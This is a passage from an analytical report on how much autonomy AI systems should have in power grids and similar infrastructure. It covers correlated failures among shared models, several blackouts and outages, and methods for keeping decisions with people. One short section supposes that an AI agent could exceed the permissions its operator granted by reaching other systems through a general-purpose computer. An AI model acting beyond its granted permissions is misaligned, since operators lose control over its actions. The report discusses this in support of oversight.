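The paper is also unclear about where the decline begins. In one place it reports fast and fairly stable convergence with three adopters of each type, and in another with six. The description of the method lists ten and twelve adopters, but one set of additional results lists eleven and thirteen. The paper does not report how many of the 50 runs fell at each level. It also omits the total number of operators, although it states that the best state required AI-enabled operators to be in the minority.

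Without those counts, a steady increase in risk could look like a threshold. Suppose that each choice by an AI-enabled operator has a 1 in 4,000 chance of sending a run into the worse state, and that there are 50 runs. If these operators take 50 turns per run, there is about an even chance that no run enters that state. If they take 600 turns per run, about seven runs do. A graph would show a stable grid at low adoption and an unstable one at high adoption, which might suggest a "critical mass", the phrase the paper uses, even though each additional AI choice added the same risk.

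Tapia and colleagues' paper did not go through formal peer review, although anonymous reviewers for a 2024 conference commented on it. The researchers describe their findings as suggestive and specific to one algorithm. They also point out that the model does not include line overloads or substation failures, so it can't produce a cascade. In the worse state, the grid is inefficient but does not black out. The shift to that state resembles a tipping point, but the researchers did not test whether reducing adoption afterwards would restore the grid.

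The paper recommends human oversight, but its experiment did not test this. The experiment varied the share of operators using AI and the range of available actions, and no run compared an AI that needs approval with one that doesn't. An "AI-enabled" operator could be a control room where people use AI to compare options and then decide for themselves. The experiment gives more support to the paper's other proposal, which is to limit the size of the actions that AI can take.

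### When operators share a fault

In RAND's simulation, each operator makes its own mistakes. Real operators that buy the same AI model might all make the same mistake at once, which would be a common-mode failure.

Suppose that ten operators each fail 1% of the time, and that the grid can cope with two failures at once but not three. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more are down together is

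Σ C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10−k), for k from 3 to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k operators out of ten. This comes to 0.0114%. If all the failures come from one shared fault, all ten operators are down together 1% of the time, so the grid is in trouble about 88 times as often. Yet each operator's own record is exactly the same.

In practice, operators might share only some of their faults:

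| Share of each operator's failures that come from a common fault | At least one operator down | Three or more down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% of the time | 0.0114% of the time |
| One in ten | 8.7% | 0.108% |
| Half | 5.4% | 0.50% |
| All | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Even if only one failure in ten comes from a common fault, three or more operators are down together nearly ten times as often as they would be if all failures were independent. The grid also spends less time with any operator down, so an inspector who counted days with a failure might think the shared model had made the grid safer.

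Besides the model itself, a shared fault could come from a software library, cloud provider or update channel, which Thapa and colleagues count as parts of the AI supply chain. Ten copies of one model won't necessarily fail together, because each uses its own operator's measurements. But a region-wide heatwave, or a bad update that reaches every operator on the same night, could make them all fail at once.

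The shared model may also be more reliable than the alternatives. If it fails 0.1% of the time, and ten separate models would each fail 1% of the time, sharing it cuts total failures by 90%. But three or more operators would be down together nearly nine times as often. Whether the shared model is the better choice depends on how much worse a regional failure is than a local one.

Individual operators have little reason to consider that trade, since each sees mainly its own failures. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 work on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They showed that a shared algorithm can look best to each user and still leave everyone worse off, because its errors coincide. On a grid, adoption could therefore pass the safest level even if every operator chose sensibly for itself.

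### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using different models, the remedy mentioned earlier, works only if the models fail at different times. Researchers have measured whether language models do, mostly with exam-style questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even ones from different companies with different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9%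 of the questions that both got wrong.

Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors because some wrong answers are tempting, to people as well as models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, models still shared more errors than the corrected baseline predicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible, the excess averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 among the most different.

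Tieman and Markou measured how similar two models were by compressing their answers to unrelated, open-ended questions together and calculating how much the answers had in common. They adjusted the measure to reflect the order of the text, not just which characters appeared. Similarity of meaning, a more familiar measure, was almost useless for choosing a backup model. Shared errors averaged 0.141 among pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 among those furthest apart.

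These estimates depend on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that signs of monoculture can virtually disappear when analysts change their definition of independence or the models and questions they include. The choice of baseline matters when an operator wants to know whether a different model would help, since some questions are hard for every model. It matters less for estimating the danger to a grid, because if three operators' systems fail in the same storm, customers lose power whether the cause was a shared design or the difficulty of the storm.

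Shared errors also reduce the benefit of consulting several models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. If each model's errors have the same variance, averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 cuts that variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, though, because an event that surprises everyone pushes every forecast off in the same direction.

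Taking a vote may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The weaker models probably lowered the vote's accuracy too, but independent errors would have largely cancelled out. For example, 15 independent models that were each right 80% of the time would have a correct majority more than 99% of the time.

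Software offers a closer parallel to infrastructure, because engineers have long considered using several separately written programs to protect against faults. In the 1980s, an experiment by Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately by people failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a replication in which AI coding agents, using 23 different models, wrote 48 versions of the same program, which also had substantial common-mode failures. In another study the paper cites, a vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. Programs written by different people therefore share errors too, and using a different model still gives some protection.

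An operator might also use one AI to check another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Simulator checks like those described earlier would probably be more independent, but they could share a fault with the AI if both relied on the same outdated map of the network.

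None of these studies measured how AI controllers fail on a real grid. A load forecaster trained on one city's weather and demand may have little in common with a neighbour's, even if both use the same type of neural network. Two control-room assistants built on the same language model probably have much more in common. To find out how much their failures would overlap, operators would have to run their systems on the same simulated emergencies, because they can't work it out from the suppliers' names.

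### Lessons from older network models

Two lines of research on cascades, both from before today's AI, also suggest that measures that protect a network in some circumstances can endanger it in others. In the model by Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht mentioned earlier, large cascades were least likely when two networks had a moderate number of connections. A few connections help because an overloaded network can pass some of its load to its neighbour, but with many connections, the neighbour's cascades also spread into the network. New connections also increase the total load the two networks can hold, so a cascade can release more of it.

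If one of the two networks can carry more than the other, the best number of connections is different for each, and the researchers warn of an arms race for capacity. Grid operators could disagree in a similar way if their AI systems traded reserves automatically, since a connection that relieves one network might put the other at risk.

But a shared AI model connects operators differently from a power line between two grids. A power line can spread failures, but it also lets an overloaded grid send excess load to the other. A shared model can give two operators the same fault, but it can't carry load between them, so it would lack the benefit that makes the first few connections worthwhile in the cascade model. If adopting a shared model helps at first, it must be for another reason, such as better forecasts. The cascade model also can't predict how many AI-run operators would be too many,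 because it moves load by fixed rules and doesn't include operators' decisions.

In simulations by Newman, Carreras and colleagues, which bear more directly on autonomy, preventing small blackouts sometimes made large ones more frequent. Demand in their model keeps growing, and owners strengthen lines after blackouts. Small and large blackouts are linked because both depend on the spare capacity this leaves. A measure that prevents small blackouts without adding capacity can also remove the events that would have led owners to upgrade.

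Suppose the city with three parallel lines, each rated for 100 MW, uses 180 MW, and its demand grows by 5 MW a year. After five years it uses 205 MW, so when one line trips, the operator has to cut off 5 MW of customers. They complain, and the owner builds a fourth line. If an AI system instead delays some water heaters for an hour, nobody loses power or complains, so the owner doesn't build the line.

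Seven years later, the city uses 240 MW, so the AI has to find 40 MW of flexible demand every time a line trips. One night a line trips and the AI can find only 20 MW. The two remaining lines carry 110 MW each, overheat and trip, and the whole city loses power. The failure is this large partly because the AI had worked well for seven years.

This could also happen with conventional software or a very skilled control-room crew, because the danger comes from how owners decide when to invest. AI might make it more likely by hiding more of the small failures, but it could also record every time it had to intervene. Owners who used that record to decide when to upgrade lines, instead of waiting for a blackout, could keep using the AI without losing the margin.

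## What recorded failures show about automation

Simulations can show only that automation might spread a failure, so evidence that it has done so must come from recorded failures. Four large failures have public records good enough to trace what the automation did and what people could have done: the North American blackout of August 2003, the US stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, and the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025. The automation in these cases consisted of protective relays, fixed trading rules and conventional software, and no modern AI agent caused any of the failures. But the automation mostly acted without anyone's approval, so each case allows a rough judgement of whether more or less autonomy would have helped.

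### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in Ontario and eight US states lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) puts the affected load at 61,800 MW, and parts of the United States had no power for two days. The trouble started in the utility FirstEnergy's territory in northern Ohio, where high-voltage lines tripped one after another for more than an hour. FirstEnergy's control-room alarm software had failed earlier that afternoon. The operators did not realise this, so they did not know how weak their network had become.

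The operators had time to act and a standard way to do it. Alison Silverstein, one of the investigators, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* that if FirstEnergy had disconnected 1,500 MW of demand, the blackout would have been "a local Ohio problem". That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW that eventually went down. Counting only megawatts, and assuming the cut would have worked, an operator should make it once the chance of the wider blackout exceeds 2.4%. An operator whose screen shows no alarms would put that chance close to zero.

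At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star power line tripped, and within minutes the failure had spread far beyond Ohio. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a technical analysis by the reliability body NERC, concludes that the protection and controls of the time could hardly have stopped the cascade once the line had tripped.

Some of that protection made matters worse. Many relays detect a short circuit from the ratio of voltage to current, which drops when a fault gives current an easy path to the ground. Suppose a relay disconnects its line when the ratio falls below 100 ohms. The line normally carries 1,000 amperes at 200,000 volts, a ratio of 200 ohms. If neighbouring lines fail, the current might double and the voltage might sag to 180,000 volts, reducing the ratio to 90 ohms. The relay then disconnects a healthy line, whose load shifts to the others. According to The Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout,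 Hindsight Is Not 20/20*, investigators had not previously known that relays could enlarge a local failure by reacting to short circuits that did not exist.

Nobody could have approved each relay trip in time, but better settings might have made the relays less likely to treat an overload as a fault. The case also suggests automating more load shedding, because a device that disconnects some customers whenever voltage stays low doesn't depend on operators seeing an alarm.

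The alarm software had no authority to operate anything, so it would not have counted as a hazard under measures of what a system may do without approval. NERC's investigators pointed to poor control of trees near lines, weak operator training and a lack of tools for seeing the state of the network, rather than accepting the alarm processor's failure as a cause in itself. All three problems had come up in studies of earlier blackouts.

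### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, with share prices already falling, a fund manager used an algorithm to sell E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means many willing buyers. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, generated much of the volume by passing contracts back and forth among themselves.

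The rule therefore reacted partly to its own sales. Let V be the number of contracts that others trade in a minute for their own reasons, s_t the number the algorithm sells in minute t, and n the number of times each of those contracts changes hands, including the first sale. Then

s_{t+1} = 0.09 × (V + n·s_t).

In a hypothetical market, trading unrelated to the algorithm's sales runs at 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the algorithm sells changes hands only once, its sales settle at about 990 a minute. If each changes hands six times, they settle at about 1,960. Above about 11 times, they keep growing until the order is complete. In the actual event, high-frequency traders absorbed the algorithm's sales for nine minutes and then sold aggressively for three, and the extra volume made the algorithm sell faster. For the next minute and a half, the high-frequency traders traded mostly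 with one another.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In the same period, "fundamental" sellers (those who were not just trading in and out), including the algorithm, sold a net 80,000 contracts, and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. Without the algorithm, fundamental sales would have been about 45,000, slightly less than purchases, although others might then have traded differently.

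At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Staff of the US market regulator, the SEC (2010), say in slides on their preliminary findings that the rebound began with that pause. The sell algorithm kept running until 2:51, by then selling into a rising market.

A trader watching the algorithm had 13 minutes to stop it before the pause, which was probably enough. But exchange staff could hardly have diagnosed the problem and agreed on a halt in the last minute and a half. The best opportunity came before the first sale, when the fund manager could have set a minimum price.

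So one algorithm needed less freedom, while the pause mechanism was useful because it acted without waiting for human approval. It could only stop trading in one product for five seconds, so a false alarm would have done little harm. Its contribution to the recovery is hard to judge from a single event, because buyers might have returned anyway. FOW also reports a second liquidity crisis at 2:45, when buyers for individual shares were disappearing, which a pause in E-Minis could not directly stop. An advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, warned that five seconds might be too short if big news moved the market.

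### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first in which excessive voltage drove the cascade. Grid operators control voltage partly with reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. The simplest is a shunt reactor, a large coil that operators connect when voltage is too high.

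The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) presents the conclusions of a 49-member investigation organised by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Voltage in Spain started to vary noticeably at 10:30. Soon after noon, power began to oscillate, first locally and then between regions of the European grid. According to Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), operators damped the oscillations by switching on extra lines and reducing the flow between Spain and France. These measures also raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range.

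Voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada trips on overvoltage protection, and 355 MW of generation is lost |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW |
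| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |

The sequence took 27 seconds. Each automatic disconnection protected some equipment but also removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further for the remaining plants. Some disconnections may have been unnecessary. Gouverneur puts the voltage on the transmission side of the Granada transformer at 417.9 kilovolts, below Spain's upper limit of 435. The panel found that many protection settings did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors'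 that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) mentions relays that measured voltage away from the point where a plant joined the grid, or that tripped without delay.

Spanish wind and solar plants had another kind of automation, which was too simple to help because it kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to output regardless of voltage. If a plant absorbs reactive power equal to 20% of its output and cuts output from 500 to 300 MW, its absorption drops from 100 to 60 MVAr, even if voltage is rising and the grid needs more. A controller that responded to voltage would have increased absorption. Conventional power stations had to support voltage, but Bialek (2026), in a presentation at Cambridge, notes that some delivered less than 75% of the required response and faced no penalty. Operators could not easily have corrected this because, according to pv magazine, they could not see the shortfall in real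 time.

The automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it could not stop a collapse that started with high voltage and may have sped it up. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from an American research institute for the electricity industry, explains that disconnecting customers tends to push voltage higher. Load shedding could have contained the 2003 blackout but was the wrong remedy here, and a relay that reacts only to frequency cannot detect the difference. The automatic separation from France worked better, and the rest of the European grid saw no significant disturbance.

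EPRI makes a strong case that there was too little automation, at least for voltage control. Operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and switched one reactor six times in three hours. Software that checks whether a grid can survive the next fault typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so after a burst of switching, operators may be relying on results that don't reflect the network's current configuration. In France, about half of the comparable equipment switches automatically. EPRI's review deserves some caution, because the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for it and own plants whose performance is in dispute. But ENTSO-E's panel also listed manual switching among the causes.

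Press summaries differ on what the panel wants done about it. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, automation must replace manual interventions. Enlit reports a milder recommendation, to analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. Enlit also quotes the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, as insisting that it "did not fail".

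Automatic reactor switching and voltage control by wind and solar plants would probably have helped, as would slower or better-placed disconnection relays. The panel found no single root cause, so it is uncertain whether any one of these changes would have prevented the blackout. The panel also tested the popular explanation that the grid had too little inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators that slows changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain's grid would have fallen out of step with Europe's even with much more inertia.

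### The Amazon Web Services outage of 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other organisations, so a fault there can stop many services at once. On 19 and 20 October 2025, one of its regions was disrupted for about 14 and a half hours. The most detailed account is AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*.

The fault began in software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Computers find DynamoDB by looking up its name in a directory, which returns the addresses of machines that can answer. The directory has hundreds of thousands of records for DynamoDB, and they change constantly as machines fail or are added. A program called the Planner writes successive plans for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor,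 carry out these plans independently, so that the service can keep working if one copy fails.

AWS describes the following sequence, though the plan numbers here are invented. One Enactor picked up plan 10, checked that it was newer than the plan in use, and started to apply it, but ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many more plans. A second Enactor quickly applied plan 50 and began to delete old ones. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, then wrote plan 10 over plan 50. The second Enactor deleted plan 10 because it was so old, although it was now the plan in use. This immediately emptied DynamoDB's directory record for the region and left an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from repairing it.

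New connections failed immediately, at 11:48 p.m. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the cause and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m. No supervisor could have intervened between the overwriting and the deletion, but afterwards people could recognise that the record was wrong and correct it, which the automation could not do.

Engineers had to intervene again during the recovery. The software that manages physical servers had lost its connections to many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers got the system working again by limiting new work and restarting some machines. Later, automatic health checks began to fail on healthy machines that had not yet received their network settings. Other software responded by taking capacity out of service,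 which left some customers with too little. At 9:36 engineers switched off this automatic response, and the connection errors stopped.

For several hours, less autonomy was better. Human approval would still be impractical in normal operation, because nobody could review hundreds of thousands of changing records. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It is also limiting how much capacity a single load balancer, which distributes traffic among machines, can remove after failed health checks. The load balancer can still act without human approval, but a mistake will remove less capacity.

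The outage also gives some support to the idea that the number of ways automated functions can interfere with each other grows faster than the number of functions. AWS had used several Enactors in case one failed, but two of them together caused the outage, although neither had broken down.

### When a system can do more than it is permitted to do

In these four cases, the automation caused damage while doing the kind of thing it was designed to do. An AI agent could also cause damage by exceeding the permissions its operator gave it.

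An operator might give an agent exactly the permissions that mark the turning point for some function and still end up beyond it, because an agent that works through a general-purpose computer may be able to do far more than its instructions allow. A relay is wired to a single breaker, so it can't exceed its permissions. Auditing an agent's written permissions would not reveal this gap, so the operator would also have to test which systems the agent can actually reach. The four failures can't be used to estimate how often an agent would overstep, since none of them involved one.

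### Averted failures and the missing comparison

In Sweden in 2022, a fault near a large transformer lasted seven seconds, which is very long for a power grid. Automatic controllers quickly switched 35 pieces of voltage equipment one after another, which EPRI says helped prevent a collapse. EPRI describes this in a few sentences of its review of the Iberian blackout, while the European panel's report on that blackout is 440 pages long.

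People investigate disasters more thoroughly than averted ones, which distorts what a collection of cases appears to show. Suppose a group of grids has 10,000 disturbances. Automation handles 9,500 of them and fails to contain 19, or 0.2%. People handle the other 500 and fail to contain five, or 1%. Investigators write a report on each of the 24 failures, and automation features in 19 of the reports, or 79%. Someone who read only the reports might conclude that automation was the main danger, although it failed at a fifth of the rate that people did.

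The full count could instead make automation look safer than it is. If operators give automation the routine disturbances and keep the difficult ones, its lower failure rate may only reflect easier work. A fair comparison needs similar disturbances handled under different divisions of work between operators and automation, which operators can set up in a simulator but rarely find in their records.

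Finding the point at which more autonomy starts to raise risk also requires knowing the risk for one function on one network at several levels of autonomy. The four failures involved different functions on different networks, each with essentially one arrangement at the time. What would have happened under a different arrangement is also partly a matter of judgement. EPRI warns that hindsight can make a blackout look more predictable and preventable than it was, and the same warning applies to any claim that a price limit or a faster reactor switch would have changed the outcome.

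The cases are more useful for ruling out simple rules. The relays that tripped healthy lines in 2003 are evidence that faster automatic action doesn't always contain a failure, and Spain's manually switched reactors are evidence that leaving an action to people isn't always safer. In both blackouts, one automatic function did harm by acting too readily, while another function might have helped if it had been automatic. A single level of autonomy for the whole grid would therefore have been wrong for at least one of those functions.

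Better evidence would have to come from disturbances that customers never noticed. For each one, operators could record what the automation did, what it was allowed to do and whether a person intervened. The Swedish fault would be one entry in such a log, and the blackouts would be rare entries among thousands.

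## Methods for deciding which decisions stay with people

If no single level of autonomy suits a whole grid, operators have to decide how much to allow for each function. They could sort functions by a few general characteristics, score each one with a formula, test rising levels of autonomy in a simulator, or grant AI authority that lapses when conditions deteriorate. These methods require different evidence, and for some functions they lead to opposite conclusions.

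### Sorting functions by their characteristics

Deciding which decisions stay with people starts with four questions: how much harm a wrong action would do, how easily someone could undo it, how much time there is to decide, and how closely the situation resembles ones the system has handled before. The system takes actions that are low-harm, reversible, and familiar, along with those that people are too slow to take, and people keep the rest.

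Sharma and Pursiainen sort infrastructure work by a similar list of criteria, which also includes the mental load on operators and any ethical requirements. They leave millisecond load balancing to machines alone, provided engineers have built in safeguards. Steady operation and predictive maintenance get supervised autonomy. Restoring service needs human approval first, because a mistake could do serious harm. In a crisis, such as a large-scale failure or cyberwarfare, people take command and set the goals and limits. They argue for these assignments from safety standards and research on crises, but don't measure whether infrastructure run this way fails less often.

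*Securing the Grid While Adopting AI*, a practitioner's article in T&D World, proposes different limits. AI could act without a person approving each action only to isolate faults and restore service around them, and only in scenarios that the utility has approved in advance. People would approve other switching plans and the dispatch of repair crews. Full autonomy would be prohibited for anything connected to the bulk power system. Sharma and Pursiainen, by contrast, require human approval for restoration but allow full autonomy for millisecond balancing.

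Whether a decision stays with a person can also depend on whether the operator first considers how quickly it must be made or how serious its consequences are. Cutting off customers to stop a frequency collapse has serious consequences and has to happen within seconds. An operator will give this decision to a machine if they consider time first, but to a person if they consider consequences first. For physical stabilisation, Sharma and Pursiainen in effect put time first.

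Sorting functions between people and AI also treats those functions as independent. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that people may need the awareness they build during one task to do the next. An operator who has adjusted voltage all day knows which parts of the network are weak before a blackout starts. If AI takes over voltage control, that operator may be slower at restoring power, even though the restoration process hasn't changed.

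Zhang, Sun and Xu (2026), in *A-CPES*, argue that an AI agent's work in energy operations can't be divided. The agent decides which problem the conventional dispatch software should solve, what to do if that problem has no solution, and how to turn an answer into a safe sequence of switching orders. If the agent has relaxed a voltage limit to make the problem solvable, a person who approves every switching order is approving the solution to a problem that the agent chose. Zhang and colleagues want rules for the whole loop to be set before the agent starts work, and they list eight ways they expect it to fail, as predictions that others can test.

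The order in which a utility makes decisions also matters. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) has utilities choose a use for AI, check their readiness, plan the project and decide whether to build or buy before they reach safeguards in the fifth step. A utility that follows this order may choose a supplier before it knows whether the product can enforce the limits the utility needs.

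### Scoring each job

*When Not to Automate*, a paper from the AI lab of the bank Santander, replaces the four questions with a sequence of numerical tests. Automating a job must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The job then gets four scores between 0 and 1, for the risk of losing unwritten knowledge, the loss of resilience, exposure to regulation and the loss of trust. A score of 0.70 or more fails the test. A job that fails on knowledge or resilience stays with a person. If it fails on regulation, AI does the work under human supervision, and if it fails on trust, AI assists while a person decides. A job that passes every test still gets human supervision if the weighted average of its scores reaches 0.60.

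The resilience score is the most relevant to infrastructure. The researchers work it out for a loan-approval job as

0.64 × 0.35 + 0.58 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.30 ≈ 0.61,

where the second number in each pair is a weight. The 0.64 measures difficulty of recovery, since the job has no manual fallback and the bank could tolerate 24 hours without it. The 0.58 reflects that the job doesn't detect new kinds of threat and passes 20% of cases to a person. The 0.60 comes from three automated systems that depend on the job, on a scale that stops at five.

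The job passes, since 0.61 is below 0.70. The researchers chose the weights by internal consensus, which makes them look like the weak point. In this case they hardly matter. The three parts are so close together that any set of weights adding up to one gives a score between 0.58 and 0.64. The facts about the job matter much more:

| What changes | Resilience score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | Passes |
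| All the weight goes to recovery | 0.64 | Passes |
| All the weight goes to threats | 0.58 | Passes |
| The bank can tolerate one hour without the job | 0.73 | Stays with a person |
| Five automated systems depend on the job | 0.73 | Stays with a person |
| A manual fallback exists | 0.51 | Passes |
| The job includes detecting new threats | 0.44 | Passes |

If the other facts stay the same, the verdict reverses when the tolerable downtime falls to between six and seven hours. Two analysts could easily disagree about that figure, and the researchers have not yet measured how often analysts give different inputs for the same job.

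The weights matter more when a job's component scores are far apart. The protocol gives a score of 0.82 to the job of resolving failures in a company's live computer systems, so that job stays with a person. Its recovery and dependence scores are both close to 1, which implies a threat score of about 0.50. If threats carried more than about 60% of the weight, the job would pass instead of staying with a person.

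In the last row of the table, a job in which people now catch new kinds of threat gets a lower risk score, so it looks safer to automate. This is odd, because catching what nobody foresaw is one of the main reasons to keep a person in a control room.

Applied to a power grid, the formula can go badly wrong. Take a protective relay that has no manual backup, can't be out of action for even a moment, never refers a case to a person, detects no new threats and has five automated systems depending on it. Its score is

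1.00 × 0.35 + 0.47 × 0.35 + 1.00 × 0.30 ≈ 0.82,

so a person should be clearing short circuits. The formula treats a short tolerable downtime as a reason to keep people, although below some point it is the reason they can't do the job. It also counts time in hours. Whether a function can be missing for a tenth of a second or a whole hour changes the score by only about 0.005.

The researchers set their numbers for finance and say that other industries would have to recalibrate them. A utility would have to do more than recalibrate, because the formula can't account for people being too slow, whatever the weights. The protocol is also unvalidated. Its example jobs are stylised, and a comparison with past automation decisions has no results yet.

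The method's best feature is that it leaves a record. The same inputs always give the same decision, so a regulator could see which fact determined it and challenge that fact. The researchers admit that a company could adjust the settings to justify a cost cut it already wanted, and they would require a named person to sign every change. Irons and colleagues also built a scoring rubric with criteria from research on human performance, but have so far tried it only on three scientific tasks, including genome annotation.

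### Raising autonomy one step at a time

An operator could also look for a turning point by experiment. It would define several sets of permissions for one function, from advice only to large actions without approval, and run each through the same simulated emergencies. For each set, it would record the average loss across all simulated years and the average across the worst 1%. If the worst-year average fell over the first three sets and rose at the fourth, the turning point for that function on that network would lie near the third.

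The emergencies should include rare faults and faults that several systems share, such as an incorrect weather feed that reaches every operator. The operator could then repeat the exercise with more of its neighbours using the same AI. It should vary the size of permitted actions separately, because RAND's simulated grid became stable again when AI could take only small actions. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a real power grid.

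When failures are rare, comparing sets of permissions by simulation takes many simulated years. Suppose the annual chance of a widespread failure is 0.1% with one set of permissions and 0.3% with the next. Detecting that difference takes about 7,800 simulated years for each set, at the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

Engineers can save most of that effort by starting each run with the rare event. Suppose a storm that takes out three lines comes once in 50 years, and the system fails to contain the damage 5% of the time with one set of permissions and 15% with the other. The annual chances are the same as before, but about 140 simulated storms for each set are now enough. However, the once-in-50-years figure is now an assumption. If it is wrong, both annual figures are wrong by the same factor, although their ratio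 does not change.

The smaller number of storms also makes it possible to include human crews. At two hours each, 140 storms take 280 hours of crew time, or seven working weeks. But a crew in a simulator knows something is about to happen, so it will probably respond faster than a crew in its fourth year without an emergency.

The operator needs a model of the network with its protection settings, records of past disturbances, and realistic behaviour for neighbouring operators and crews. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026) traces a failure of AI in grid operation to gaps in such data. The data lacked rare disturbances and local faults that spread within milliseconds, and the sensors recorded too slowly to capture them. A simulator built from the same measurements would leave out the same events. It would also give misleading results if it assumed the official protection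 settings, because many settings in use before the Iberian blackout did not follow the rules.

After testing the AI in the simulator, the operator can run it on the live network without authority to act and compare its proposals with what people do. How much the operator learns depends on the function. In the earlier example of a regional grid, the AI proposes 200 voltage changes a day. If engineers find no serious error in 90 days, or 18,000 proposals, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 6,000, provided that errors are independent and conditions stay similar. Restoration produces 30 proposals in a year with one blackout, so even if engineers find no serious error in them, the error rate could still be almost 10%.

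Running in parallel also does not show the effects of the AI's own actions. If the AI proposes raising the voltage and nobody does, the next measurements come from a network that its proposal did not affect. The AI could tend to overcorrect, and this would become visible only once it had control.

The next step is therefore to give the AI a small amount of real authority. Bilal and colleagues describe the practice in computer networks, where engineers apply a change to a small part of the system first and reverse it automatically if errors rise. A grid operator could start by letting the AI control one of its 40 transformers. That would reveal many ordinary faults, but not the danger that all 40 step up together during a power shortage.

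Operators would do well to write down the criteria for moving from pilot to production before the pilot starts. Idaho National Laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO*, the introduction to an online planning tool, lists such criteria among the things a utility should end up with. Without them, a pilot in which nothing went wrong can look like proof of safety when it went well only because there was no storm.

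### Authority that lapses when conditions deteriorate

Testing can't cover every emergency, so an operator may prefer limits that work even if nobody foresaw the failure. The operator restricts the actions the AI can take, using separate software or hardware that the AI can't alter. It also decides in advance which signs will mean the AI loses its authority, what takes over then, and who may restore it.

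*SORA-ATMAS* (2025) tests a version of this for city services, with AI agents for weather, traffic and safety. The traffic agent can reroute vehicles only under validated weather conditions, and the system switches to a fallback in high-risk cases. The checks took less than 100 milliseconds, which is quick for traffic. On a power grid, they could take up nearly all of the 104 milliseconds in which relays normally cleared a short circuit in the Oak Ridge simulation, so a grid operator would have to run any such checks beforehand.

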